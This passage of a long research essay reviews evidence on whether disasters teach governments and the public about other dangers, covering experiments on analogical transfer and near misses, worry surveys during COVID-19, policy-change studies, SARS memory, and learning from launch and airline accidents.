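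A good deal of help restored transfer. In the final experiment, 23 students worked through three examples with questions that directed them to the goal, the obstacle and the method in each. The experimenters also reworded the puzzle slightly to mention that the rays must reach the tumour at the same time. A week later, 17 of the 23 solved the puzzle without a hint. The experiment cannot show which aid mattered most, because the students had all of them.

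The directed questions were useful because students without them often wrote about irrelevant similarities between the stories, such as a hero who saves the day. People might make the same mistake with disasters, and conclude from a fire and an epidemic that every emergency needs brave nurses and firefighters.

Comparing cases also helps people learn outside puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, studied novices learning negotiation strategies and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately.

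Governments mostly face disasters under the conditions in which these students did worst. The events come years apart, and different people study each one, with health officials investigating an epidemic and engineers a dam failure. An inquiry that compared a flood, an epidemic and a long power cut, asking what the responders to each were trying to do and what stopped them, would come much closer to the conditions in the last row of the table. It would also cost little compared with almost any other preparation.

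It would lack one advantage the students had, though, because the experimenters wrote the stories to share a solution they knew. Nobody can be sure that a flood and an epidemic share one, and whoever points out the likeness may be wrong.

### The likeness people notice

People do make connections unprompted when two problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak cite earlier work in which a single conspicuous surface similarity was enough, even after several days. This suggests how overspecific reactions could arise without anyone deciding that other dangers matter less. A new virus reminds people of the last virus. A nuclear accident reminds them of other nuclear accidents, even if it happened for the same underlying reason as a past epidemic, such as nobody having the authority to act on an early report. A shared type of hazard is easy to see, so it prompts memory, but people usually have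 to work out that two disasters share a causal mechanism or a failed institution.

A surface likeness can also mislead. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates to recommend a response to an imaginary international crisis. He varied details that recalled either the failure to stand up to Hitler or the war in Vietnam but had no bearing on the decision, such as whether refugees fled in boxcars or in small boats. These details affected the students' recommendations. Two companion studies found a similar effect among experts. In these, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

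The experiment with students was small and used an invented crisis. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, looked for an effect on predictions about real events and found much less of one. In their first two experiments, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, everyone read an invented newspaper article that described the United States as either tough or conciliatory in negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

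If people carried the lesson over, they should have been less hopeful when American policy matched the policy they had just seen fail. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores meant more hope of a peaceful outcome, 132 students in Belgium averaged about −12 when the policies matched and about 0 when they did not. In a replication with 392 British adults, the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of about 14 and 15.

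Across all four experiments, the effect was tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It was about three times as large among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. This is some cause for concern, because a lesson from another danger will have the most influence where people know little, and hardly anyone knows much about the most serious existential risks.

The effect was larger when a leader drew the lesson for the audience. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans in which a president defended a foreign policy. Adding a historical analogy increased the belief that he had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications worked just as well as the analogies.

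Ghilani and colleagues left their participants to apply the lesson themselves, whereas Blair and colleagues had a president apply it for them. The two sets of experiments measured different things, but this contrast resembles the one between students with and without a hint. Officials, who use historical analogies constantly, can therefore supply the hint, but a bad analogy from a president may persuade people as well as a good one. Participants in the laboratory also get only one hint, while after a real disaster several people offer different hints at once, and each has something to gain from being believed.

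### The solution that crowds out others

In the tumour experiments, the better a lesson carried over from a story, the less students looked for other solutions. Students who had read no story suggested a wider range of ideas, including making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays or shielding it. In the 1980 experiment with the parade, 28% of those without a story made a suggestion of this type, compared with 16% of those who read about the parade and 2% of those who read about the attack.

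This hardly matters for the tumour, because the story's solution is a good one, but it would matter a great deal after a disaster whose remedy only partly suits the next danger. For example, a country that stopped one epidemic by closing its borders may think first of closing them again, even when the next pathogen is already inside the country.

People also carry over solutions that don't work. In another of the 1980 experiments, students invented their own plan for capturing the fortress before they saw the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading the radiation over time fails because the healthy tissue receives as much of it as the tumour. Some of these students may have written the idea down without believing in it, because the instructions asked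 for every idea.

### When a near miss makes people careless

Gwern's view is that nothing bad happens in a true warning shot, so experiments on near misses are especially relevant. A near miss shows that a disaster could have happened, but it also adds to the record of times when none did.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

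People seem to become complacent easily after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that information about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of the risk, apparently because they mistake good luck for resilience. According to a press release on Newswise, professional risk experts made this mistake as well as members of the public. In related hurricane experiments, people who learned of an earlier storm that did no harm were less likely to take precautions than people who learned of no earlier storm. A reminder of what could have gone wrong, such as a neighbour's empty car flattened by the storm, removed the effect.

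Some drop in concern is reasonable. Suppose a family thinks its house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10% chance of serious damage in a storm, or weak, with a 50% chance. Its estimate of the danger is 30%. If the house comes through a storm unharmed, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is sturdy from 50% to 64%, and the estimate for the next storm falls to 24%. But if the family already knew that the chance was 30%, it would learn nothing new from coming through one storm, and any drop in concern would be a mistake. A drop would also be a mistake if the storm had turned away before reaching the town, because the storm would not have tested the house.

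Most of these results come from people imagining themselves in a written scenario, and real behaviour may be less fickle. An article in Crisis Response describes earlier research on the many people in South Carolina who, in 1996, evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Researchers expected these people to ignore warnings about Hurricane Fran later that summer, but found no such "cry wolf" effect. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

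All of this concerns single hazards. If people can draw opposite lessons about hurricanes from a hurricane that missed, they are unlikely to learn about a different danger from a near miss unless somebody explains how close it came. Often nobody can explain this, because the event is secret, as Arkhipov's refusal was, or because observers disagree about whether there was any danger, as they did over Sydney.

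### The worst flood anyone remembers

Actual disasters are probably less ambiguous as lessons about future disasters of the same size, but they can mislead people about larger ones. In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates reported on interviews with people who lived or worked on American flood plains. They tended to treat the worst flood they had known as the upper limit, so they saw a need to prepare for a flood of that size but not for a larger one.

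The worst flood a person remembers is a poor guide to the worst they may yet see. If each year's highest water level is independent of the others and the climate and the river do not change, every year is equally likely to have the worst flood of the period. Someone who remembers *n* years and stays for another *m* therefore has a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m*) of seeing a flood worse than any they remember. With 30 years of memory and 30 more years of residence, the probability is 50%.

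The calculation does not estimate how much worse the new record will be. A river may beat its old record by only centimetres. For wars and epidemics, where the largest events are many times the size of typical ones, the next record could far exceed the last.

Beckstead granted that people may apply lessons from one disaster to a worse one of the same kind. Kates's evidence casts doubt even on that, and it fits Shulman's point that extinction-level versions of familiar dangers are neglected.

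Some flood-plain residents may have recognised the danger of a much larger flood but decided they could do nothing about it, because protection can cost a household more than the house is worth. An interview about what people expect can't fully separate failing to imagine such a flood from sensibly refusing to spend the money.

### Whether fear of one danger spreads to others or crowds them out

Knuth, Kehl, Hulse and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Perception, Experience, and Objective Risk*, surveyed 1,045 survivors of emergencies in seven European countries to find out whether living through one hazard makes people worry about others. The survey covered fires, earthquakes, floods and terrorist attacks. People who had experienced one of these thought it more likely to happen to them again. There was some sign that their concern extended to the other hazards, but this effect was weaker.

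This result does not prove that the survivors had learned too narrow a lesson, because sound reasoning produced much the same pattern in the worked example about hazards A and B. A flood survivor who remains calm about terrorism may be reasoning correctly. The tumour experiments are better evidence that people learn too narrowly, because the general's solution does apply to the tumour and a student who fails to use it has missed something.

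Knuth and colleagues measured how likely people thought an event was, not what they had done about it. Preparation could carry over to other dangers more than worry does, because a family that buys bottled water, torches and a radio after an earthquake is also better prepared for a flood, even if it never thinks about floods.

A more pessimistic hypothesis, which psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one danger means less about others. If it is right, a warning shot such as a great pandemic could leave people less worried about nuclear war than they were before.

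In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh, Bartie and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. In the second survey, respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

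Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) examined worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. People who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, but people gave climate change less attention as they gave the pandemic more.

The strong version of the hypothesis looks wrong, at least for climate change, which was already a familiar and well-organised cause before the pandemic. Concern about a little-known danger might have fallen more. The positive correlation between the two worries is also weak evidence that one caused the other, because anxious people worry about many things. These surveys are consistent with Beckstead's claim, since they show that concern about climate change persisted through the pandemic, not that the pandemic increased it.

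The loss of attention may matter more for policy than the level of worry, because legislatures and ministers have limited time. A government could stay as worried about nuclear war during a pandemic as it was before, and still do nothing about nuclear war for two years.

### Students, households and governments

Most of the people in these studies were undergraduates or householders, and governments differ from them in ways that could make it easier or harder to carry over a lesson. Having more people should make it easier. If each of ten officials had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing that a past disaster was relevant to a new danger, the probability that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. That official could then tell the other nine, and in the laboratory a hint was usually enough.

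The estimate is optimistic because officials in the same department tend to miss the same things, given their shared training and habits. It also assumes that the one who notices can persuade the rest. Acting on a hint is also harder for a defence ministry than for a student, who only had to try an idea on paper. To learn from an epidemic, the ministry must find staff and money and trust a colleague from another field.

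Governments can also make up for people's poor memory and failure to notice similarities by setting up a permanent office to record and compare many disasters, which a single householder is unlikely to do. But governments also divide hazards among departments, so officials routinely face the same change of setting that kept most of the students from applying a lesson to a new problem.

Even when concern spreads from one danger to another, it may not lead to reform. Susan Fiske's review of surveys and experiments on nuclear war, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), opens with the example of a friend with cancer who had reason to believe she had a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend understood the diagnosis, believed she could do nothing to change the odds, and did not worry very often.

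Her case is a reason not to read too much into measures of worry, including the opinion polls that follow AI incidents. People can accept that a danger is serious but neither worry nor act, because they see nothing useful to do. A disaster might change that by showing that some precaution works, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same. And a public that draws no lesson about other dangers from a disaster may still benefit if a few officials use the occasion to pass a broader reform.

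## Statistical and comparative studies of reform after disasters

Researchers assess whether a disaster changed policy by counting hearings and laws or, where accidents are frequent enough, by comparing accident rates before and after. Most of the studies look for change only in the field where the disaster happened, so they are weak evidence on whether disasters lead to reform on other dangers. A few, however, bear directly on Beckstead's claim.

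### What to count, and how a count can mislead

Birkland's early models tracked attention, which is the easiest outcome to count. Laws are closer to what matters, but a simple count treats a one-line amendment the same as a complete overhaul, and agencies may never enforce either. Accident rates are the best measure because they show whether anything became safer, but researchers can use them only for events like plane crashes, not for nuclear wars.

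Researchers can easily overestimate how often disasters lead to reform if they study only the disasters that did. Suppose ten of every hundred serious disasters lead to a major law. A historian who starts from the laws will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters bring reform, although the other ninety disasters led to no major law. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), who reviewed the research on policy change after crises, note that a crisis can also end in stalemate, symbolic gestures or a stronger status quo.

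Another mistake is to credit a disaster with a reform that was already under way. The Exxon Valdez spill explains why the Oil Pollution Act passed in 1990 after a long deadlock, but it explains much less of what the Act contained. This complicates the question of how closely a disaster must match a future danger. If a reform's content comes from bills drafted earlier, a narrow disaster can lead to a broad law, and a disaster with broad implications can lead to a narrow one because no broader bill was ready.

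Accident rates can also mislead, because they tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nothing has changed. If a hundred factories each have a constant 10% chance of an accident every year, ten of them will have one in a typical year. The next year, on average, only one of those ten will have another, so an analyst who followed only the factories with accidents would report a 90% improvement. Any reform that follows an unusually bad year will therefore look more effective than it is.

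### Birkland on attention and learning

Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He included failures of reform as well as successes, which reduces the bias that comes from studying only successes. An important factor in his explanation is whether an organized group is ready to use the event to press for change. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for federal work on earthquakes and could bring proposals to Congress after each one, but no comparable group did this for hurricanes. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, also notes that these events work differently across policy fields.

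This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a pandemic will teach governments about a different danger. That danger would need its own organised advocates to persuade people that the pandemic was relevant to it.

Birkland's second book on the subject, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), sets a stricter test. Reiners (2007) explains in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that Birkland counts a policy change as learning only if the people involved took in something new. In Birkland's model, an event raises attention, groups mobilise and debate what went wrong, and a new policy follows. The process can stop at any stage, but people may still use the experience after a later event. Birkland looked for changes in how society understands the problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances.

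Aviation security, one of his fields, shows why the stricter test is useful. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, many officials suspected a bomb. A White House commission recommended better detection of explosives, among other things. Investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour in a tank. The security reforms may well have been sensible, but the crash was not evidence for them. In September 2001, hijackers took over four aircraft with small knives and no bomb. A count of reforms would include those after 1996 as a success, even though the crash was not the kind of event they addressed and the next attack exploited a different weakness.

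Birkland (2009) asked whether officials drew the correct lessons from 11 September. Few events have led to as much new law, and the United States remade much of its emergency management after the attacks. Yet it responded badly to the next great emergency, Hurricane Katrina, which was a natural disaster rather than an attack.

### When one reform opens the way for another

Kingdon, whose 1984 book made the term "focusing event" familiar, was more hopeful. He thought that an opportunity for reform in one field raises the chance of reform in a neighbouring field, and he called this spillover. Politicians who have won with one kind of proposal look for another like it. The coalition that passed the first law can often move on to the second and cite the first as precedent. For example, Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railways in 1980.

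Spillover can happen even when nobody sees a deep similarity between two dangers, which is an advantage because the tumour experiments suggest that people rarely see one. But it depends on overlap between the fields. Airlines, trucks and trains have similar economics, and the same arguments about competition apply to all three. Pandemics and nuclear weapons share almost no advocates, agencies or legislative committees, so spillover from one to the other would be much harder.

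Spillover from one safety campaign to the next is also difficult to prove. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 and a coal mine safety law in 1969, but an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968. The earlier success on cars may have helped the mining law pass, or the explosion might have been enough without it.

*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) is a statistical study that examines how economic crises affect social, environmental and morality policy, fields that vary in how closely they relate to the economy. It uses punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy mostly changes in small steps, with an occasional large jump. In the fields only distantly related to the economy, small steps became more typical and large jumps less likely, but the jumps that did happen tended to be extreme.

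This is close to a direct test of Beckstead's claim, with financial trouble in place of a catastrophe, and it mostly supports the claim. A crisis in one field seems to have made reform in other fields rarer, most likely because of the limit on attention that appeared in the COVID-19 surveys. The exceptional jumps may partly reflect a generalised response, though an extreme change is not necessarily an improvement.

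### Near in subject, near on the map

*The Logic of Policy Change after Crisis* (Nohrstedt and Weible, 2010) tries to identify which disasters should matter to which policy fields. It distinguishes policy proximity, or how close a crisis is in content to the field, from geographical proximity. The paper builds on the advocacy coalition framework, a theory in which rival groups with settled beliefs compete to control a policy field. According to Nohrstedt (2005), the framework treats an outside shock as necessary for major change, but researchers still need to find out what happens inside the field between the shock and the reform. In response, Nohrstedt and Weible argue that different kinds of crisis change the incentives to act in different ways.

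The two kinds of closeness give four combinations, which the table applies to one country's nuclear safety policy. The expectations in the table are inferences from the incentives involved, not quoted from Nohrstedt and Weible.

| | In the same country | In a distant country |
|---|---|---|
| **Close in subject** | A reactor accident at home: critics have fresh evidence, officials must answer for the failure, and major reform is most likely | A reactor accident abroad: the evidence is still relevant, but defenders can say that their own reactors are different |
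| **Distant in subject** | A severe flood at home: money and attention go to the flood, though officials may review shared services such as evacuation | A severe flood abroad: officials have little reason to do anything |

Geography affects how people see a risk. Birkland notes that professionals know about the earthquake threat to areas outside California, such as Memphis, but the public there takes it much less seriously. This is a mistake, because the fact that famous earthquakes happen elsewhere does not make Memphis safer.

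However, a distant disaster can still lead to reform. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022, while Japan later restarted some of its own. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002, though a later government extended the reactors' lives. Fukushima helped opponents of nuclear power win a long-running dispute, so Germany's decision was partly a reform already under way. The case shows that a disaster's effect depends greatly on the existing politics of the country responding to it.

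Geographic distance would hardly matter for the largest catastrophes, because a level 1 event would be close to every government and none could dismiss it as a foreign problem. Such events would still vary in how close they were in subject to the future danger, and Beckstead based his argument on that kind of closeness.

Most accounts of reform after a shock describe groups that mobilise to get what they already wanted. In *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, Nohrstedt later suggested that the process is less deliberate. If he is right, even a good table of incentives will predict individual cases rather badly.

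### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises

*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares cases from three fields and includes a chapter on focusing events by Birkland and Megan Warnement. Responses varied widely, and the type of crisis did not determine the type of response. Some governments took cosmetic measures that concealed inaction, while others tightened standards, demanded more disclosure or reorganised the responsible agencies.

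Such comparisons can also show whether a lesson about institutions learned in one field is applied in others. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the United States broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. Congress had already addressed this kind of conflict of interest in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Yet the government created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 with a similar combination of duties. Until after the Fukushima disaster, Japan kept its nuclear safety regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

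The history supports Beckstead's view over that of Mindermann, who hoped that the failure of one institution would teach people about others like it. The flaw was the same and the remedy was known, but officials in other fields seem to have needed their own disaster before they applied it. This is only one example, though, and agencies that separated these duties before a disaster would go unnoticed.

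### Countries that remembered SARS

The spread of COVID-19 in January 2020 allowed a cleaner test of memory. The virus that causes it is a close relative of the one behind severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which infected about 8,100 people in 2003 and killed 774 of them. In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) asked whether countries that had experienced SARS reacted sooner to COVID-19.

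The study first examined Google searches between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no known cases. Google scores each country from 0 to 100 according to the share of its searches that contain a word. The average score for "coronavirus" was 9.2 across 178 countries and territories outside mainland China. Places with SARS deaths in 2003 scored about 19 points higher than the others, after allowing for income, population, early COVID-19 cases, trade with China and continent. Places with any SARS cases scored about 13 points higher.

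Ru and colleagues then studied the measures that 142 governments adopted up to 10 May 2020. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a measure on a given day if it has not yet done so. The table shows how much that chance rises with each doubling of confirmed cases, calculated from their coefficients. It covers only the strictest version of each measure.

| Measure | Countries without SARS deaths | Countries with SARS deaths |
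|---|---|---|
| Close schools | 52% | 153% |
| Close workplaces | 26% | 152% |
| Cancel public events | 66% | 105% |
| Restrict gatherings | 11% | 40% |
| Restrict movement within the country | 32% | 103% |
| Restrict international travel | 15% | 70% |

Governments with a memory of SARS deaths were thus much more responsive to rising case numbers. These figures are more reliable than the percentages in the paper's summary, such as 195% for workplaces, which come from dividing one hazard ratio by another. But they only describe how steeply the chance of action rose with cases. If that chance started low enough, a country could still act late despite a steep rise.

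Another possible explanation is that SARS reached the countries with the closest links to China, which had the most reason to worry about another Chinese outbreak. Ru and colleagues controlled for trade and continent, and found the same pattern outside Asia. This weakens the alternative explanation, but only ten places outside mainland China had SARS deaths. Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, is one of the few outside Asia. With so few cases, another trait these places share, such as heavy air traffic or capable health agencies, could explain much of the difference.

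In the 2021 published version, Ru and colleagues add that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing, and that early attention in those countries was associated with larger falls in share prices. This broad response came 17 years after SARS, which is within Ord's suggested limit of a few generations for how long such a lesson might last. The results cannot show whether the response came from people's memories of SARS or from the agencies and procedures set up after it.

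This is the best statistical evidence that a close match helps. It does not show that a close match is necessary, because it compares only countries that had SARS with countries that did not. Testing Beckstead's claim fully would require checking whether governments with recent experience of a terrible earthquake or nuclear accident also reacted sooner to COVID-19 than governments with neither. If they did not, the case that reactions are overspecific would be much stronger.

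### Rocket failures and a fault in the method

In 2002, a piece of insulating foam came off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis, which returned safely. This looks like an ideal warning, because the same fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and killed its crew of seven. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* contrasts NASA's minimal investigation after Atlantis with the response to Columbia, when a commission reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

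The two events matched in hazard, mechanism and institution, so poor fit cannot explain the difference. The Atlantis event, however, caused no harm, and a harmless warning shot, in Gwern's sense, is the kind of event that organisations find easiest to ignore.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft. Of more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai used a model to estimate that, after a year, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they gained from failures, compared with 34% of the knowledge from successes. The organisations learned little from small failures and near misses.

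*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that use a similar method, in which the researcher predicts each outcome from running totals of earlier successes and failures. This method can show apparent learning even in random numbers, which is a serious objection to these studies.

A long series of launches that succeed or fail purely by chance shows why. If the launches are grouped by the number of failures so far, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes ending in one failure, because the count rises after each failure. The failure in each group therefore always comes when the number of past successes is highest. A regression will make it look as if successes make failure more likely and, to balance this, failures make it less likely. Running totals also wander without settling around a fixed level, so chance patterns pass standard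 significance tests far too often.

Records of American liver transplants show the size of the problem. The standard method suggested that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery. The analysts then replaced the real outcomes with random ones and repeated this 1,000 times. Although the random data contained no learning, the method found an apparent learning effect that was, on average, about twice as large as in the real data (a coefficient of −0.35 per hundred past deaths, against −0.17).

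A better test is whether an outcome depends on the last few outcomes rather than on the whole history. In a study of 111,619 transplants, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk for the hospital's next patient was 0.74 percentage points higher, from a base of about 1.1%. Deaths further back, up to the tenth previous transplant, had no clear relation to the outcome. A hospital may need months to investigate a death and change its procedures, so the next few operations may be too soon to show learning. Even so, this result is reason enough to put little weight on the precise figures for rockets until someone reanalyses those launches with a sounder method.

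### Airlines and accidents with many causes

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined whether airlines learn more from accidents with similar causes or from accidents with varied causes. The study covered 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories.

Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes with an entropy index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An airline scores 0 if all its causes fall in one category, 0.64 if two are mechanical and one is pilot error, and 1.10 if it has three causes in three different categories. The researchers compared each airline's score over three years, with recent years weighted more heavily, to its rate of accidents and incidents in the following year.

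Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across an airline's accidents predicted 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The same increase in variety within single accidents predicted 0.88 fewer. Both effects are large, although rates vary greatly between airlines.

Repeated experience of the same cause helped much less. In the full data, earlier errors of a given type did not reduce later errors of that type. A reduction appeared only for accidents with a single cause, where each earlier accident predicted about 16% fewer of the same type. If people learned best from accidents that resembled their last one, the effect should have been stronger and not limited to accidents with a single cause.

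One airline executive's story suggests why variety might help. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics checking an engine warning forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked deeper and found that everyone was hurrying because it prized on-time departures so highly. Either accident alone would have been easy to blame on the person who made the mistake. Comparing two stories helped students in the tumour experiments for much the same reason.

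The result has other possible explanations. Airlines with more accidents usually have a wider variety of causes, and the two measures are closely correlated (0.82). Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the number of accidents, but the effects of such closely related measures are hard to separate, and some of the improvement may be ordinary recovery after a bad run. Variety might also reflect the quality of the investigation, since a careful investigator will find more causes in the same wreck. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticizes this study too, but the criticism is weaker here because the study uses a three-year window, which resembles the suggested remedy, and its main result concerns the variety of accidents rather than their running total.

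If the finding holds, it shows people learning across causal mechanisms, which is broader learning than Beckstead's claim suggests. It does not show learning across hazards, because every case is an aircraft accident or incident. In each case, the company that suffered the event also investigated it and had to prevent the next one. Mindermann's grouping by what went wrong, instead of by type of disaster, is fairly well supported under these conditions, but they favour learning much more than those facing a defence ministry that reads about an epidemic.

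The benefit appeared mainly among specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. The large national carriers, the most complex companies in the data, showed no sign of learning from the variety of their own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan had expected something like this, because in complex organisations information stays within departments and powerful people shape investigations to protect themselves. The separate estimate for generalist airlines is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit, but a test on all the airlines together did find a difference between specialists and generalists.

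Governments look much more like the large carriers. Those carriers did become safer as the whole industry gained experience, probably through better technology, regulation and information about other airlines' accidents. An outside investigator can supply some of that information. The National Transportation Safety Board, whose reports Haunschild and Sullivan used, investigates accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines as well as in the air. It can therefore notice when tired crews or a neglected warning cause harm in more than one kind of transport, which a railway or an airline would be unlikely to see from its own records.

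## How officials and advocates choose the lesson

A disaster usually has several causes, and each suggests a different reform. Suppose a ferry sinks because a tired crew left a door open. Their company rewarded punctuality, and the ministry responsible seldom inspected ships. A warning light for the door would prevent one kind of sinking, whereas limits on working hours could also prevent crashes on railways and roads. Officials and advocates often have to choose among such reforms within months and without all the facts.

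Officials and advocates usually choose a lesson in five steps, though the order varies. They name a cause, blame someone for it, recall an earlier event that seems similar, and link the lesson to a proposal that somebody already wanted. An inquiry settles the official account. People can make the lesson narrower or broader at any step. A close match between an event and a future danger may have no effect if nobody influential points it out.

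### Naming a cause and finding someone to blame

People tend to accept a hardship as bad luck until someone persuades them that human beings caused it and could prevent it. The political scientist Deborah Stone, in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022), sorts the causes people give for a hardship into four types. An accidental cause is fate or chance, such as a hurricane. An intentional cause is an act by someone who knew it would do harm, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that chose profit over pollution control. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with a bad result nobody wanted. A mechanical cause is a person or machine that carries out someone else's design without judgement, such as a clerk who applies a harmful rule exactly as written.

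The type of problem officials see in a disaster determines who has to act. For decades, American officials blamed road deaths mainly on careless drivers, so the remedy was to educate drivers. In the 1960s, Ralph Nader and other campaigners argued that manufacturers were selling cars that killed people in crashes they could have survived in safer cars. The crashes hadn't changed, but this argument gave Congress a reason to regulate the manufacturers.

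Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, studied such disputes in 15 cases and describe two simultaneous contests. Office-holders and their critics fight over blame, while defenders and opponents of existing policy fight over whether the event discredits it. A participant may present the event as an unfortunate incident that requires little change, as a threat to arrangements worth defending, or as an opportunity to replace failed arrangements. The contests can end differently, so a minister may resign while the policy survives.

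*Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008), the last chapter of a book of case studies, calls the aftermath of a crisis a framing contest. The book's cases suggest that leaders do better when the cause seems to lie outside their control, when they have not been in office long, and when experts rather than politicians run the main inquiry. The same disaster can affect governments differently. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, one of the book's cases, killed 543 Swedes and 179 Finns, most of them on holiday. Sweden's prime minister faced severe criticism for a slow response, including from an official commission, while Finland's leaders suffered much less political damage.

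Fifteen cases can suggest which conditions matter, but not how often each outcome occurs. They also help explain why few people support a broad lesson. A leader under attack wants to blame something small or beyond anyone's control, while the opposition wants to blame the leader. Neither gains much from showing that many other agencies have the same weakness, particularly if the opposition used to run some of them.

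### The precedent that comes to mind

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis thought four things mattered most in determining which past events leaders learn from: whether they experienced the event firsthand, whether it came early in their adult life, how much it affected them or their country, and how many other events they knew to compare it with. Leaders also tend to pay much more attention to what happened than to why. They repeat a policy that worked or avoid one that failed, even when conditions have changed.

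The historian Ernest May similarly argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American officials usually seized on the first parallel that occurred to them, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which aggressors had taken in the 1930s while the democracies stood by.

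Leaders can evidently generalise, since Truman applied a lesson from fascist attacks on countries in Europe and Africa to a communist invasion in Asia. But these were all armed attacks. Neither Jervis nor May gives much reason to expect a leader to apply a lesson from an epidemic to a weapon.

It is also hard to tell whether analogies change decisions or only help justify decisions already made. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified records and interviews with officials to examine the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argues that analogies help officials define the situation, judge the stakes, find a possible response, and assess that response's chances of success, morality and dangers.

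Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea saw the war as an invasion from the north instead of a civil war, and concluded that intervention was right and could succeed. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced towards its border. Khong argues that this memory explains why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over the heavier attacks his generals wanted. A general wish to contain communism can't explain the choice, because it was compatible with every option for intervention. The memory of Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, made the stakes seem even higher.

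George Ball, the under secretary of state, proposed a different precedent. Vietnamese communists had defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, only eleven years earlier. Ball's colleagues replied that France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home. They rejected his precedent, although it matched the location and enemy more closely than Korea did and turned out to be the better warning.

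Khong's evidence is strongest where the Korean analogy explains the particular option Johnson chose. The private records he uses are weaker evidence than they may seem, because officials also try to persuade each other in private. Johnson's officials might also have feared China without thinking of Korea, though it is hard to imagine that the memory made no difference.

### The return of 1918

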